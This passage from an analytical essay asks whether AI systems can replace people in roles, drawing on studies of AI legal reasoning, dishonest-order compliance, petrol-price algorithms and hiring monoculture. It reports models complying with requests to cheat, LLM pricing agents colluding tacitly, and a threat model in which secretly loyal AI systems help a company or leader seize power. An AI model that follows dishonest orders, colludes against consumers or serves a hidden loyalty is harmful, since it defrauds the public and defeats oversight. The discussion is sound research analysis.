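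In a legal reasoning experiment, GPT-5 followed the law every time, while federal judges did so a little more than half the time, according to the French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. The Czech trade magazine Computertrends puts the judges at 52 per cent in *AI jako soudce*. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50.

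Posner and Saran think the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule that would give a bad result. This is plausible about judges in general, but the two experiments don't do much to establish it. In the car accident case, sympathy made no significant difference to the judges, so it can't explain why they departed from the law so often. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture that Posner gave in April 2026, mentions that some judges made factual or legal errors. In the war crimes case, sympathy did matter, but Spamann and Klöhn treat it as bias, and it could work against a defendant whom the judges disliked. The point about local function holds whether the judges were wise, biased or careless, because the models' outputs differed from theirs for the same inputs.

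In a larger comparison, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would do or to consider sympathy for the parties, which is a little more encouraging than what Posner and Saran found.

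This may explain why language models look unscrupulous in Köbis's experiments and rule-bound in Posner and Saran's. In both, the models mostly followed the text they were given, whether it was a client's wish to cheat or a line of precedent. The people were also following requests, but they gave weight to things their instructions didn't mention.

### Refusing, leaking and bending the rules

A role includes everything its holder does in it, including things the job description leaves out. A bookkeeper's job description includes keeping the accounts, but probably not refusing to hide income, telling an inspector if her manager hides it anyway, or accepting a recent widow's form two days after the deadline. Staff in a benefits agency may warn their superiors that a new procedure is producing wrong letters, although nobody hired them to do so.

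Trade unions have long known that much of a job falls outside the rulebook. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by doing exactly what their rules require and nothing more, and the workplace slows down, sometimes badly.

The unwritten part of a job is hard to copy because it leaves few records. In his lecture, Posner said that language models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning that judges put in their opinions, without the motives behind it. In the war crimes experiment, for example, sympathy strongly affected what the judges decided, but their opinions didn't show it. A model that learned from such opinions would learn a version of the job that differs somewhat from what judges do. Posner also objects that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. That seems right, but Spamann and Klöhn found the same thing in federal judges.

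Refusals leave even less of a written record. An official who talks a minister out of an unlawful order is unlikely to write a memo about it. Often there isn't even a conversation, because the minister expects a refusal and never gives the order. The official's readiness to refuse then affects what the government does, but a developer who collected every document in the ministry would find no example of it.

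People's unwritten habits also include taking bribes and doing favours for friends, and employers and the public might be glad to lose those habits. Wanting a better official is reasonable, but someone who welcomes the change for this reason is no longer claiming that the new official does what the old one did.

### Orders that need many people

Refusal matters most when an order needs many people to carry it out. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that even dictators depend on other people. Anyone planning a coup must first win over many soldiers and civil servants.

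In March 1920, a paramilitary brigade marched into Berlin and the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Most of the army's commanders refused to defend the elected government, which fled. But many senior civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and workers joined a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days. The generals' refusal had helped him take Berlin, but he couldn't govern without the cooperation of people who had never agreed to work for him.

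Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this obstacle. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, and would no longer need human supporters. The leaders of an AI company could also build systems that seemed to serve everyone but were secretly loyal to them. *AI-enabled coups* names these three groups as the most likely to attempt a coup and says one could happen in an established democracy. The argument is a forecast about systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, so the experiments with dice can't confirm it.

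A dishonest order is less likely to be carried out when it has to pass through several people who might each refuse. Suppose it has to pass through three people, each of whom complies 42 per cent of the time, as the human agents did in the die-roll task. If they decide independently, the order gets through about 7 per cent of the time. With three machines that each comply 93 per cent of the time, it gets through about 80 per cent of the time. Real colleagues watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and one refusal may encourage others to refuse or frighten them into complying. But an organization whose members sometimes refuse dishonest orders can be much less likely to carry them out than any single member, which benefits people outside it.

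### Training models to refuse

One reply is that developers can train models to refuse. An AI system that reliably rejected unlawful orders might do better than people, many of whom have carried out terrible ones. Unlike the generals, it would not have stood aside for Kapp.

The experiments provide some support for this. The models complied less often in the tax game than in the die-roll task, and Petrova suggests that the subject of tax may trigger stronger cautions that developers built into them. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested are also old by now, and results can change a good deal from one model to the next. GPT-4.1 followed the law half the time in the car accident case, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months later, always did. The 93 per cent figure may therefore not hold for other tasks or models.

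Köbis and colleagues also tested safeguards. The protections already in the models did little to stop the cheating. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to condense the AI companies' ethics statements into a short reminder about fairness and integrity, and Scientific American reports that adding it had a negligible to moderate effect. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on the particular kind of cheating, such as an instruction never to misreport income, placed at the end of the user's message rather than in the background instructions that users don't see. Even this did not stop the cheating completely, and Köbis points out that nobody could ask every user to write a ban for every possible misuse.

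A ban of this kind has to name the offence in advance. A human bookkeeper can recognize a new kind of fraud when someone proposes it to her, but that readiness is much harder to write down. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes law as a guide for AI systems and concedes that law won't cover every case. One remedy is a collection of earlier decisions that a system could consult in new cases. Another is to limit the system's authority, as agency law does for employees and other agents. *Legal Alignment* holds that current systems can't yet make the complex moral judgements these cases require, but expects that they may improve. Limits on authority seem more useful for now, because a system that has no power to move money can't embezzle it, even if ordered to.

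Another difficulty is that an AI system's refusals depend on whoever trains it, who can also remove them, whereas a soldier's conscience does not come from his commander. Training might therefore protect the public from a dishonest customer of an honest company, but not from a company or government that trains its own systems to obey, which is the case that worries Davidson and colleagues. Customers have some influence too. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which people choose the AI agents that act for them, so the spread of each kind depends on how many people adopt it. Someone who wants to hide income has a reason to choose an agent that will help. A crooked accountant could also help him, but can serve only a limited number of clients.

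Even if developers overcome all this and produce models that refuse exactly as often as people do, the models might not refuse in the same cases. For example, if all ten members of an office's staff receive the same ten improper orders, there are a hundred responses in all.

| Staff | How they respond | Refusals | Orders that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | Five refuse every order and five carry out every order | 50 | None |
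| Ten copies of one model | All refuse the same five orders and carry out the other five | 50 | Five |
| Ten systems that decide at random | Each refuses half the time | About 50 | Almost certainly none |

The average is the same in every row. But in the office with ten copies of one model, all ten carry out the same half of the improper orders, and a dishonest manager only has to find out which ones. The random systems behave more like the people until someone repeats an order. A person who refuses on principle will probably refuse again, but a system that decides by chance has about a 97 per cent chance of carrying out the order at least once in five attempts.

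In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 followed the law 50 per cent of the time and the judges 52 per cent, but these similar averages do not show that GPT-4.1 decides like a judge. A model that always applied the law of the place of the accident would also score 50 per cent, because it would be right under Wyoming's rule and wrong under South Dakota's standard. So would a model that tossed a coin. The judges did neither, since all of them followed the law in two of the eight versions of the case.

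Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's did. They regard consistency as generally a virtue in decision-making, and it usually is, since a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. But consistency can be a weakness in refusing orders, because if one copy of a model accepts an order, the others probably will too.

Human successors don't match their predecessors case by case either. When a judge retires, the next one will decide some cases differently, so every retirement seems to break Chalmers's condition, yet the courts carry on. The range of people in the job usually stays about the same, because new judges come from much the same population as the old ones. That population includes some people who will refuse an order that most of their colleagues would accept. To keep that range in AI systems, developers would have to reproduce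 the minority who refuse as well as the average, and few employers are likely to ask for that.

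## Petrol stations that switched to pricing software

The AI systems in the dishonesty experiments took instructions from people. As a handover proceeds, AI systems will increasingly have other AI systems as colleagues, customers and competitors, and software that behaves well among people may behave differently among other software. German petrol stations provide a way to check this. Many have only one rival nearby, and from 2017 some apparently let software set their prices while others kept their existing pricing methods.

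### How economists identified the software

German stations must report every price change to a federal office within a minute, and apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used these records for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The records do not show which stations used pricing software, and fuel companies and software suppliers are secretive about it.

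So the economists looked for sudden changes in how many times a day each station changed its price, how large the changes were on average, and how quickly it responded when a rival changed its price. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of these shifted sharply within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of the stations (3,323) met this test. More than half of them did so in the spring or summer of 2017, and a trade magazine reported that such software had become available in Germany that summer. Stations whose number of daily price changes shifted typically went from six to nine.

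This method will have missed some adopters and mislabelled other stations. One supplier, a2i Systems, told the economists that it had never been active in Germany, although it had claimed otherwise in its advertising. A station might also look like an adopter just because it was reacting to a rival's software. But in 390 areas with two stations, only one of the two was ever classified as an adopter, so having a rival with software was evidently not enough to be classified as one.

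### One station, then both

A station's margin, which is the price of a litre minus tax and the wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents. Assad and colleagues estimate that the software raised it by 0.8 cents, or about 9 per cent. The increase alone doesn't show that competition had weakened, because software might be better than people at predicting demand or following wholesale prices.

To separate these explanations, they compared stations that had a rival in the same postcode with stations that had none. Better prediction should help both. But average margins did not change significantly at stations without a rival, and their highest prices fell by 1.2 cents a litre. Adopters' margins rose by 0.9 cents where there was a rival. Someone who tested the software only at isolated stations would have found nothing wrong with it, and might have thought it was good for drivers.

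The most revealing comparison covers nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations. In 780 of them neither station adopted the software, and in about 100 both eventually did.

| Station 1 | Station 2 | Average margin in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | Starting point |
| Software | Person | No detectable change |
| Person | Software | No detectable change |
| Software | Software | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

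Where both stations adopted, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

Suppose an inspector must approve the software for each station. She installs it at station 1 while a person still sets prices at station 2, and the average margin stays the same. She then returns station 1 to human pricing, tries the software at station 2 and gets the same result. She approves both installations, but when both stations use the software, the average margin rises by more than a third.

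She would do better to install the programs one at a time and check after each, because the change would then follow the second installation. She might still blame the second program, though it could be identical to the first. She would also have to wait, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

"No detectable change" refers to the two stations' average margin. Assad and colleagues point out that the adopter's margin might have risen while its rival's fell, in which case the first replacement would have mattered to both owners without a detectable change in the average.

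### Why the neuron series is different

A simplified market with two stations and two prices, high and low, shows how this can happen. Each morning, each station sets its price after seeing what the other charged the day before. A human manager always charges the low price, hoping to win customers or avoid losing any. A program charges whatever its rival charged the day before. Suppose a brief shortage pushed both stations to the high price and has just ended.

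| Who sets the prices | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two managers | high, high | low, low | low, low |
| A program and a manager | high, high | high, low | low, low |
| Two programs | high, high | high, high | high, high |

The program's local function differs from the manager's on only one input. Both charge the low price after a rival's low price, but after a high price the program charges the high price and the manager charges the low one. Next to a manager, the program departs from the manager's rule for a single day, then returns to the low price because the manager has charged it. Next to another program, it receives a high price every morning and keeps charging the high price. Its rule is the same in both cases, but its neighbour sends it different inputs.

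Real programs can also go wrong by reacting to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, describes two simple bots on Amazon that responded to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Either bot would probably have set an ordinary price if it had been competing with a human bookseller.

Nothing like this can happen in the neuron series. Compare a brain in which a surgeon has replaced some neurons with chips to the same brain left alone, and suppose every part starts in the corresponding state. Each chip gives the output its neuron would have given, and the surgeon has kept the same links between parts, so corresponding parts receive the same signals at the next moment. They then move to corresponding states again, and the same reasoning applies to every later moment. This is true however many neurons the surgeon has replaced,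 and in any order.

This works only because each chip matches its neuron on every input, as Chalmers requires. If the chips matched only on the usual inputs, a small error that the surrounding neurons would have corrected might persist once chips had replaced those neurons too. Another chip might then receive a signal that its neuron would never have received.

The requirement also greatly reduces the checking needed. Twenty posts, each held by a person or a program, can be filled in 2^20 ways, which is more than a million combinations. If every program matches its predecessor on every possible input, one check per post is enough. If the match is only approximate, passing all twenty checks is little evidence of how most of those combinations would behave.

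### High prices without an agreement

The example took the program's rule as given. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), Clark and Ershov's summary of the petrol research they helped conduct, explains why a program that is only trying to make money might come to behave this way. Sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high if each answers a price cut with a cut of its own. How well this works depends on how quickly they notice and respond.

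Suppose two stations each earn €100 an hour at the high price and €70 at the low one. If one of them cuts its price, it takes all the customers and earns €140 an hour until its rival matches the cut. Both then stay at the low price for ten hours before returning to the high one. If the rival's manager takes ten hours to respond, the station that cut first gains €400 and then loses €300, so it ends up €100 ahead. If the rival uses a program that responds in six minutes, the station gains only €4 and still loses €300. A program that experiments with prices and keeps what works will learn to stay at the high price, without sending any message to its rival.

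The behaviour of the German stations fits this explanation fairly well. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a price cut immediately with its own cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The year's delay before margins rose would also fit if the programs needed time to learn, since learning programs in simulated markets can take a long time to settle on stable strategies. Public price reporting, which Germany introduced partly to increase competition, also lets a program detect a rival's price cut almost at once.

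However, nobody outside the software companies knows whether the programs learned in this way. Some programs choose whatever price looks best at the moment, given how rivals have behaved, and economic theory implies that they can't reach a collusive outcome. Assad and colleagues found one published description of a petrol pricing program, and it seems closer to this kind than to the kind that experiments.

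Pricing programs may not need to learn in order to raise prices. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models an algorithm as a rule that gives a seller's price for each price its competitor might charge. This rule is the seller's local function. Two sellers choose such rules and can revise them only from time to time. When only two prices are possible, the monopoly price is the only stable outcome for standard profit functions. With more possible prices, both sellers still earn more than they would under competition. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) also finds that simple pricing rules can raise prices in a model where the sellers are still competing.

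A single replacement isn't always harmless, either. In Harrington's model (*Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, 2020), software that an outside developer designs to adjust prices to changes in demand weakens competition even if only one firm adopts it, and more so as others follow. This doesn't match the German result for two-station areas, but the German data don't show who designed each station's software or whether neighbours bought the same product. If neighbours did, the supplier could also pass information between them, a connection their managers never had.

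### Whether the software was responsible

Stations weren't assigned software at random. Adopters were in more densely populated areas, faced more competition, and may have been better run. This is a serious objection because a simple comparison of margins shows almost no effect, and the increase appears only after the economists correct for differences between adopters and non-adopters.

Assad and colleagues base their correction on each station's brand. A head office can help its stations adopt by paying for part of the equipment or training the staff, and it decides this for the whole country, without regard to conditions in one postcode. So they predicted whether each station would adopt from the share of its brand's other stations that had, and then measured how margins varied with the prediction. When they used a randomly chosen brand instead of the station's own, the effect vanished,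 as it should if the method is sound. A second method, based on local broadband quality, gave similar results for individual stations, but they couldn't use it for pairs of rivals because the broadband data cover areas larger than a postcode. The result for pairs therefore depends on the brand method alone, and on about 100 postcodes where both stations adopted.

A brand might have changed other things when it introduced the software, such as its attitude to price wars. But the increase occurred only where both rivals had adopted it, so both brands would need to have changed at about the right time. That is possible, though less likely than the explanation Assad and colleagues prefer.

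The size of the increase is less certain than the pattern. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) estimated 28 per cent for two-station areas in an earlier version of their paper, and 38 per cent a year later. Clark and Ershov give almost 40 per cent for areas with two or three stations, after a change in the signs used to detect adoption. A notice from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, for a talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) keeps the central finding and extends it to areas with three stations, where margins again rise only if all three adopt.

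*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, lists the 2020 version of the study as "Weak positive", whereas *Multi-Agent Risks* says the figures strongly suggest that the programs learned to collude. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company. Their data are good evidence that pairs of programs behaved differently from single ones, but somewhat weaker evidence about the cause.

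### Language models as sellers

The simulations that first raised concerns about collusion mostly used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running score of how well each one works. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two obstacles to using such programs in practice: they often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model, by contrast, can start from a written instruction in almost any market.

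Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models as sellers in simulated markets. The models raised profits at consumers' expense, though nobody told them to collude and they had no direct way to communicate, according to *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). That paper tests a market in which sellers decide how much of several products to supply, and the models divided the market between them. If each seller keeps largely to its own products, little competition remains to drive prices down.

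These markets are much simpler than real ones. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) notes that the fear of collusion comes mainly from studies in which sellers choose only a price, while sellers on a platform also decide how much to advertise. Sellers might keep prices high but spend the extra profit outbidding one another for advertising space. They might also learn to compete less on advertising, which could lower their costs and even the prices shoppers pay. The German stations were real businesses, which answers part of this objection, but they probably didn't use language models.

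AI may replace customers as well as sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint from the AI company Anthropic for building both shopping and merchant agents with its model Claude. An AI shopper that compared every seller in seconds could make undercutting more profitable than it is now, so replacing the customers might undo some of the effect of replacing the sellers. Experiments in which only the sellers are AI systems can't test this.

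### Testing the rule instead of the market

Competition law barely addresses any of this. Courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, as requiring an express agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how hard this makes it to deal with programs that arrive at high prices on their own. Clark and Ershov think a firm that independently adopts pricing software would not break competition law in most countries. This changes if competitors use a common supplier to coordinate, as tenants alleged in more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, a company whose software helps American landlords set rents.

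Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators run a program through simulated markets before anyone uses it, and flag it if it punishes price cuts to keep prices high. This would test the program's local function directly, and could expose a dangerous response at a station where it had not yet mattered. They add that a program's pricing rule, unlike a person's, can be read in its code. That is much less true of a language model, which has no written pricing rule. Regulators could only test it on a sample of situations, which might easily leave out the one that arises when the shop next door installs its own language model.

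## Many employers screening applicants with one model

Chalmers's surgeon replaces each neuron with one chip, so the number of parts in the brain stays the same. The argument depends on this because Chalmers's definition of functional organization begins with the number of parts. A handover might not preserve that number. If ten companies each replace the recruiter who reads their applications with screening from the same supplier, one model does the work of ten people.

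Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one system. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out fields planted with one variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that sharing a system can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

### Ten recruiters or one model

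Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each has a 0.2 probability of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about 0.0000001. If they all use one model with the same error rate, the probability is 0.2, because all ten act on the same mistake.

In an intermediate case, all ten employers share one draw 60 per cent of the time and judge separately the rest of the time. The probability that all ten reject her is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.0000001, or about 0.12.

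| How the employers judge | Each employer's error rate | Average number of wrong rejections | Probability that all ten reject her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.2 | 2 | 0.0000001 |
| Together 60% of the time | 0.2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Always together | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

An auditor who checked each company separately would find the same error rate before and after the companies switched to one model. Only someone who followed an applicant from one company to the next would see a difference, which matters a great deal to the applicant because she needs only one job.

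Real recruiters aren't fully independent either, because they may share prejudices or admire the same universities. But they also differ in their needs and tastes, and in luck, such as whether they read an application before or after lunch. A replacement could match each recruiter's odds of accepting an applicant exactly and still change the overall result, if chance now sways all ten decisions the same way. This can happen without the employers reacting to one another, whereas the petrol stations' programs raised prices by responding to each other.

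### One worker with many records

In Chalmers's scenario, one worker does everyone's job. This preserves the organization, despite looking like an extreme monoculture, because the worker keeps a written record of the state of each part.

The lamp network from earlier shows why the records matter. Suppose one clerk takes over both A and B and keeps a card for each. At every tick she looks at the button and both cards, works out the new states from the old ones, and then updates the cards. The lamp still lights at tick 4. The network still has two parts, even with one clerk, because the cards can show four combinations and each combination affects what happens next.

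Now suppose she saves paper by using one card for both parts. The card can show only on or off, so she can't tell whether someone has held a button down for one tick or two. She will get the lamp wrong however carefully she works.

Ten employers who each accept or reject an applicant can produce 2^10, or 1,024, patterns of decisions. A model that scores her once and sends every employer the same verdict can produce only two. A shared model could instead keep a separate file for each employer, with that employer's requirements and past hires, and judge her afresh each time. One machine would then be doing ten jobs, much as Chalmers's worker does. But the files would have to affect the decisions, because a model that applies the same rule to the same résumé every time will give all ten employers the same answer.

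### One supplier and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model on the results of at least 50 people who already do that job, and the model either recommends an applicant or doesn't. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 42 per cent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection, because an employer with about 2,400 applications for a job is unlikely to look at those pymetrics did not recommend.

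In 42 cases, companies shared a model with at least one other company, though few people applied to two companies with the same model. More commonly, different companies' models scored the same game results, because an applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days.

Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation. Among those who applied for ten, 4 per cent got none. If every application had an independent 42 per cent chance of failing, the figures would be about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. This comparison is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found far more people rejected for every job than chance would produce. The 4 per cent is only about 20 people, since 522 applied for exactly ten jobs.

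Some of these people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability to check this. They compared the records with an experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in quality, which would make even separate recruiters agree more often.

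A simulation partly addresses this problem. pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, so everyone in the sample was suitable for some jobs by pymetrics's own standard. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues limited each person to jobs that attracted some of the same applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from every job below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

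### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

An obvious remedy is for employers to buy from different suppliers. This would work better if different models made different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. Good models will agree on the right answers, so the comparison used only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

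This comparison is with chance, not with people, who also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Still, the similarity appears in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three rival companies. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

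One likely cause is that companies train their models on much the same text. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) used much smaller models to test the effect of shared training data. They trained one model on German loan records to predict whether a borrower was a good risk, and another to predict whether the loan was large. Sometimes both models learned from the same borrowers, and sometimes from different borrowers in the same records. The models made about as many errors either way, but they were more likely to be wrong about the same people when they had shared data.

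Sharing a model doesn't always have this effect. In a test on photographs, models built on one large existing model were less likely to fail on the same pictures than models trained from scratch were. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 60 résumés and 20 language models. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest for the same job description. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got no interview. A single shared model would leave out 75 per cent, because the same quarter would get every interview. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

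The most recent study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. The researchers had models from ten companies choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate.

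The models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates before post-training and 17.3 per cent afterwards. Ten coin tosses per candidate would exclude about 1 per cent. Post-training also made the models' choices depend more on how well a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy. Selection therefore improved as agreement increased, and better selection probably explains most of the agreement.

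The post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones, although the researchers varied age by changing only the graduation date. The study used fairly small models and short, structured profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not apply to real recruitment.

### When employers lose as well

Employers may have reason to object to sharing a model. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a shared model may not find them better staff, even when it is more accurate than their recruiters.

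In their set-up, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the applicants independently, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the top person on either list must be better on average than the second person on that list. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

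Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under these conditions, no matter how good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of what the other did. Yet the firms would hire better people if both kept their recruiters.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, one applicant in a large pool is outstanding and the others are all equally good. A recruiter ranks her first 60 per cent of the time and otherwise far down the list. The algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 10 per cent and far down the list the remaining 20 per cent.

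| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's chance of hiring her | Firm 2's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 49% | 39% | 88% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

If two recruiters each overlook her 40 per cent of the time, independently, both overlook her 16 per cent of the time. Two firms using the same algorithm hire the top two names on its list, so they both miss her whenever the algorithm does, which is 20 per cent of the time. Firm 1 gains by buying the algorithm, and Firm 2 then gains slightly by doing the same, but both end up worse off than when they started.

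Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver takes the route that suits them best. They also imagine a committee that needs to hire two people. It ranks the applicants and hires the first, then can either hire the second person on the list or rank the remaining applicants again the next day. Under their conditions it should rank them again, because a new ranking may correct mistakes in the first ranking.

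The result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better than a recruiter. If it ranked the outstanding applicant first 90 per cent of the time, sharing it would give better results than using two recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst-case loss to a hiring market when employers receive such shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. The theorem therefore shows that employers can lose, but gives little reason to expect large losses.

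### The case for sharing a model

The strongest reason for employers to share a model is accuracy. Suppose the shared model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified applicants and separate recruiters wrongly reject 20 per cent. A qualified person who applies for ten jobs would then average half a wrong rejection with the shared model, instead of two. Her chance of being rejected for all ten would still rise from almost nothing to 5 per cent.

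*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether rejection by every employer is as common as the simple arithmetic implies. When employers hire in turn, each hire leaves the pool, so the applicants who remain move up the next employer's list. The number of jobs is the same however employers choose, so monoculture should leave about as many people without work as varied screening does, though probably different people.

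This is a good objection to the claim that a shared model will cause mass unemployment, but it offers less comfort to the people ranked lowest. When companies recruit separately, bad luck at one has little bearing on an applicant's chances at the next, but a shared model may rank the same people last every time they look for work. If the model also ranks people lower for their age, whole age groups may have to wait longest for a job.

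Sharing a model can even help some applicants. In a further simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer had one vacancy and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers. Sending many applications also mattered less, which helps people who have little time to fill in forms. Under random selection, someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, but with a shared model they were only about twice as likely.

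Consistency between employers is also useful. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues cite a finding by Kline and colleagues that 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant's treatment depended heavily on where she applied. With one model, a correction would reach every employer at once, but so would a new fault.

A shared model is also easier to audit. Pymetrics could rerun its models on the same 939 people under identical conditions, which would have been impossible with hundreds of recruiters. But pooling results across jobs can hide disparities. When pymetrics's researchers pooled all the jobs, they found no racial disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues checked each job separately and found that in 10.6 per cent of those they could test, the models selected Black applicants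 at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group.

### Keeping some judgements separate

Applicants can get much of the benefit of varied screening even if only one or two employers screen independently. If nine of the ten employers share a model and the tenth keeps an independent recruiter with the same error rate, the probability that all ten reject a qualified applicant falls from 0.2 to 0.04. If two employers keep independent recruiters, it falls to 0.008.

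Employers could also add some randomness to their screening. Suppose all ten use the shared model, but each interviews a random tenth of the applicants the model rejects. The probability that a qualified applicant gets no interview is then 0.2 × 0.9^10, or about 0.07. But employers would also interview more unsuitable people.

Bone and colleagues propose that firms train models on their own data instead of the same public collections, and that regulators measure how closely different firms' decisions match. These measures seem more promising than requiring firms to use different suppliers, because rival companies' models can make very similar mistakes.

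Employers have little reason to do any of this on their own. In the two-firm example, a firm that kept its recruiter after its rival bought the algorithm would reduce its own chance of hiring the best applicant from 40 to 39 per cent. Most of the benefit would go to the applicant and the rival.

Regulators are also poorly placed to notice the problem. American agencies collect anonymous totals from each employer, so they can't tell when the same person has been rejected everywhere. Discrimination law covers traits such as race, age and sex, and the people whom every model rejects may not share any of these. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues therefore suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get data from the screening companies, which may be the only organizations that hold one applicant's results from many employers.

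## Automated debt notices in Australia

A handover may remove unwritten duties such as noticing mistakes. The neuron-replacement argument depends on the ability to notice mistakes, because the patient has to be able to form accurate beliefs about himself. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented case of an organization that automated a task and lost much of its ability to notice wrong results.

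The scheme was meant to recover social security overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led a Royal Commission into it and delivered her findings in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) includes her preface and overview.

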